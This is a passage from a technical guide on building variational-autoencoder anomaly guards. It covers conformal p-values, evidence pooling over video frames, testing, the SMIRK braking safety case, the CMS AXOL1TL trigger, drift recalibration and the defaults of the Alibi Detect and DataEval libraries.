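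For inputs that arrive in batches, such as a day's payments, the engineer can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this works for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 inputs and q = 10%, however, a lone anomaly needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples.

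A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate means 720 false alarms an hour. Drivers would not tolerate that, so a guard for video has to combine evidence from many frames.

### Pooling evidence over successive frames

False flags come in clusters because successive frames show the same scene, so runs of three start more often than the roughly one frame in a million expected if flags were independent. Pooling still helps with faults that last, such as rain or a dirty lens, but it delays the alarm.

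The driving guard built by Cai and Koutsoukos pools evidence in three steps. For each frame, it draws N codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes them, and measures the squared error between the frame and each reconstruction. It converts these errors into N p-values, using 2,040 calibration images. The second step combines the p-values into one number:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

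This is a martingale, which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets in a fair game that the p-values will be small. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected winnings never grow, so a large M is evidence that the frame is unusual. The third step adds up the evidence over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The guard raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Subtracting δ at every frame keeps S near zero in normal driving. The table shows how this works when all ten p-values have the same value in every frame, with N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156, one of the settings Cai and Koutsoukos used.

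| p-values | ln M | Change in S per frame | Frames until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 | Stays at 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | Stays at 0 | Never |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | +1.7 | About 94 |
| 0.001 | 37.6 | +31.6 | About 5 |

They tested the guard on 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of them, the rain gradually became heavier than in any training image. The next table gives each detector's fastest setting with no false alarms. The last row is for deep SVDD, a simpler network that learns to map normal images close to a fixed point. Deep SVDD pools over a sliding window of 20 frames.

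| Detector | False alarms | Missed | Average delay | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 codes | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| VAE, 10 codes | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| VAE, 20 codes | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

At the speeds in the test, a car travels about 25 metres during the 0.93-second delay. Part of that delay is harmless, because the rain was at first only slightly heavier than in training. The version with 20 codes was too slow for the simulated camera, which delivered a frame every 50 ms. Deep SVDD was faster to compute and raised the alarm sooner, so the VAE was not the best choice here.

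The perfect counts are not conclusive. Zero false alarms in 108 approaches is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% per approach, and zero misses in 92 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, but they don't describe a separate set of drives for this search.

The theory behind the martingale doesn't fully apply either. All N codes come from the same frame, so a normal frame that is hard to reconstruct makes all N p-values small at once. During one normal approach, a speed limit sign had this effect until the car had passed it. Cai and Koutsoukos also leave out the two 1s in the p-value formula, which keep p above 0. Without them, p can be exactly 0, which makes M infinite.

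Pooling p-values from different inputs can raise the false alarm rate, because all of them depend on the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a calibration set with unusually low scores makes all later p-values too small. Bates and colleagues calculated that if Fisher's test, a standard way to pool p-values, pools three times as many inputs as there are calibration examples, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. The engineer should therefore set the final alarm threshold τ by running the whole guard on complete normal drives that were not used for calibration.

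### A test plan

The test inputs should cover the known ways VAE scores fail. For a guard trained on highway images, they might include the following.

| Kind of input | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Near shift | An unfamiliar highway, light fog | Score responds only to drastic changes |
| New content, familiar texture | A city street | Score depends on texture alone |
| Simpler than normal | A covered lens, a single-colour image | Reversed ranking |
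| More complex than normal | Random noise | Correction that outweighs the likelihood |
| Sensor fault | Missing pixels, a frozen picture | Misleading latent code |
| Rare but normal | A tunnel, low sun | False alarms |

A frozen picture can look perfectly normal in every single frame, so the guard also needs a check that the image is changing.

The engineer must not use these inputs to choose the score, the layer or the threshold. To measure how much such tuning inflates a guard's test results, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers, none of them VAEs, against nine threats such as new classes, blur and changed brightness. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the same threat as the test. Adding examples of the other eight threats instead did not reliably improve them, and Dang and colleagues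 recommend tuning on in-distribution data alone if the threat is unknown. Their in-distribution data included the classifier's own mistakes as examples of what to reject.

They also found a better compromise than the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. The better threshold maximises the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. This criterion does not account for how rare errors are, so it can cause many false alarms in a system that makes very few errors.

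The engineer should train the VAE with several random seeds, since the brain-scan experiment showed that the seed alone can change the results noticeably. The test should also include simple baselines, such as average brightness, PNG file size and a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels, because a VAE that doesn't beat them isn't worth the computing time.

Another simple alternative uses signals from inside the guarded system. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controlled by a large vision-language-action model. A linear function of the model's internal values estimates how much of the task remains, and their detector flags the robot when it falls too far behind schedule. They report that their detector is competitive with detectors trained on labelled examples, although it needs no OOD labels.

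Finally, the engineer should count how many of the guarded system's errors the guard prevents and how many correct outputs it blocks. Guérin and colleagues found that the monitor that best detects OOD inputs isn't always the one that catches the most errors. They also found that a monitor improves if its builder first removes the training examples that the guarded network gets wrong.

### An emergency brake with a safety case

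*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case (a structured argument with evidence) for a pedestrian emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A neural network detects pedestrians, and a guard rejects detections that don't resemble the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The guard is a plain autoencoder from the Alibi Detect library, and its score is the squared reconstruction error.

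Borg and colleagues made several design choices by trial and error. When the autoencoder received the whole camera image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object changed the total error too little to be detected. They therefore gave it only the part of the image around the detected object. They switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable. To set the threshold, they used simulated cylinders as known outliers and chose a value that rejected about as many images as there were outliers in the validation data.

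A team that had not developed the network then tested it on new data. The table shows the number of images in which the network wrongly reported a pedestrian or missed one.

| Error | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed men, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
| Missed women, all distances | 74 | 87 |
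| Missed children, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The guard rejected every cone, pyramid and similar object, and without it the system would have exceeded its limit on false detections. But it also blocked 2,762 correct detections, 92% of which were of men. It may have treated one or more of the simulated male figures as unfamiliar. The guard had blocked just 21 correct detections in the developers' own test, so the problem became visible only with independent data.

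The system still met all its requirements, because they allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and it missed 3.2%. A separate requirement for each group of pedestrians would have revealed the difference. How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the fallback. In Cai and Koutsoukos's design, a false alarm causes an unnecessary handover to another controller or a human, but here the car may not brake for a person. Such a mistake is permanent, because an object stays rejected after a single rejection.

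Inputs chosen by an adversary are harder to guard against than natural shifts, and the automotive safety standard that Borg and colleagues followed explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

### A VAE that selects particle collisions

The largest documented deployment of a VAE detector is probably AXOL1TL, at the CMS experiment. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million collisions per second, far too many to store, so fast electronics called the level-1 trigger select which to keep. Most trigger rules select collisions with specific, predicted signatures, but AXOL1TL selects collisions that differ from ordinary ones, because these could reveal physics that nobody has predicted.

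The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes how the anomaly detector AXOL1TL operated in 2024. To save time, it ran only the encoder and scored each collision by the sum of the squared latent means. It worked alongside CICADA, a second detector trained to imitate an autoencoder's score, and each needed only 50 to 80 billionths of a second per decision. Together they selected over four billion collisions, almost 740 million of which no other trigger rule would have kept.

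Physicists set the threshold by how much data they can keep. Keeping 1,000 collisions per second means flagging one in 40,000. Pearkes (2023) reports that, in a test on one simulated signal, adding AXOL1TL at this rate increased the share of signal collisions kept by 46%, and at 10,000 per second by 133%. The whole level-1 trigger keeps about 110,000 collisions per second.

A false alarm here only wastes some storage, so the trigger can run at a precision too low to be useful in a car. Its detection rate for unknown physics can't be measured, because nobody has found any in these data. The CMS Collaboration also reports that the trigger is biased towards collisions with many particles and high energies, most of which the other triggers already keep.

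The choice of score is still changing. According to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026), the 2025 version of AXOL1TL scores collisions by squared reconstruction error. At the same total rate, it keeps a larger share of most simulated signals than the previous version. It also adds a network that extracts features, so the improvement may not come from the new score. ATLAS, another detector at the collider, has introduced a trigger that combines a VAE with an adversarial network. While studies continue, its first-stage rate is 1 collision per second, against a target of 500.

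Before AXOL1TL selected any data, it ran on a parallel copy of the trigger system. Summers, presenting the work for CMS, explains that the copy's decisions did not affect which collisions the experiment kept. Engineers can test any guard this way, recording its alarms for some weeks without acting on them, to learn its real false alarm rate before a mistake can do harm.

### Drift and recalibration

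The conformal guarantee no longer holds when normal inputs change, for example because a lens ages, the seasons change or a software update alters the colours. Even a small drift matters because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. If normal scores follow a Gaussian, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in their mean raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 2.1%. An equal fall lowers it to 0.4%, and the guard may then miss more faults without anyone noticing.

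P-values make drift easy to monitor. On normal data, about a tenth of them should fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The engineer can plot this distribution every week and investigate if it stops being flat. AXOL1TL and CICADA both need such monitoring and periodic retraining, because changes in the beam or detector shift their scores. The CMS Collaboration credits its rate-controlled thresholds with making operation practical under these conditions.

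Replacing the calibration set with recent data restores the false alarm rate, but it can make the guard accept a fault. If dirt builds up slowly on a lens and the engineer recalibrates every month, the guard may never raise an alarm. Before each recalibration, the engineer should therefore check on a labelled sample of the recent inputs that the guarded system still handles them correctly. It also helps to keep a fixed set of old faults and confirm after each recalibration that the guard still detects them. A change to the VAE's weights, the camera or the image processing always requires a new calibration.

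### What software libraries leave to the user

Alibi Detect, the library behind the emergency brake's guard, also offers a VAE detector. Seldon's documentation page *Variational Auto-Encoder* warns that a good threshold is often hard to find. The user supplies either a threshold or a batch of data and the approximate percentage of it that is normal. An engineer can also use the second option for calibration, by supplying clean held-out data and giving the percentage as 99 to get a threshold with about 1% false alarms.

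The detector scores inputs by mean squared error, the only method the page lists as supported. By default, beta is 1 and the decoder's standard deviation is 0.05, so its variance v is 0.0025. In the linear model, every direction with a variance above 0.0025 would stay active if the code had enough dimensions. A VAE with these defaults may therefore behave much like a plain autoencoder and reproduce faults along with normal content. The detector can also score each pixel separately, which helps with small defects.

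DataEval, a library for checking datasets, has a similar detector, documented for version 0.65.0 in *Out-of-Distribution VAE*. By default, it trains for 20 epochs and draws 10 codes per input. It also sets the threshold from the training data during training, and assumes that 100% of them are normal. The threshold is therefore the highest training score, so a single odd training image can raise it so far that the guard flags almost nothing. Users can avoid this by running the raw-score function on held-out data and computing their own threshold.

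Neither page lists a setting for KL warm-up or free bits, though both libraries accept a custom loss function. The detectors return a score and a yes-or-no answer for each input, so the user has to add conformal p-values, pooling over time and drift monitoring.
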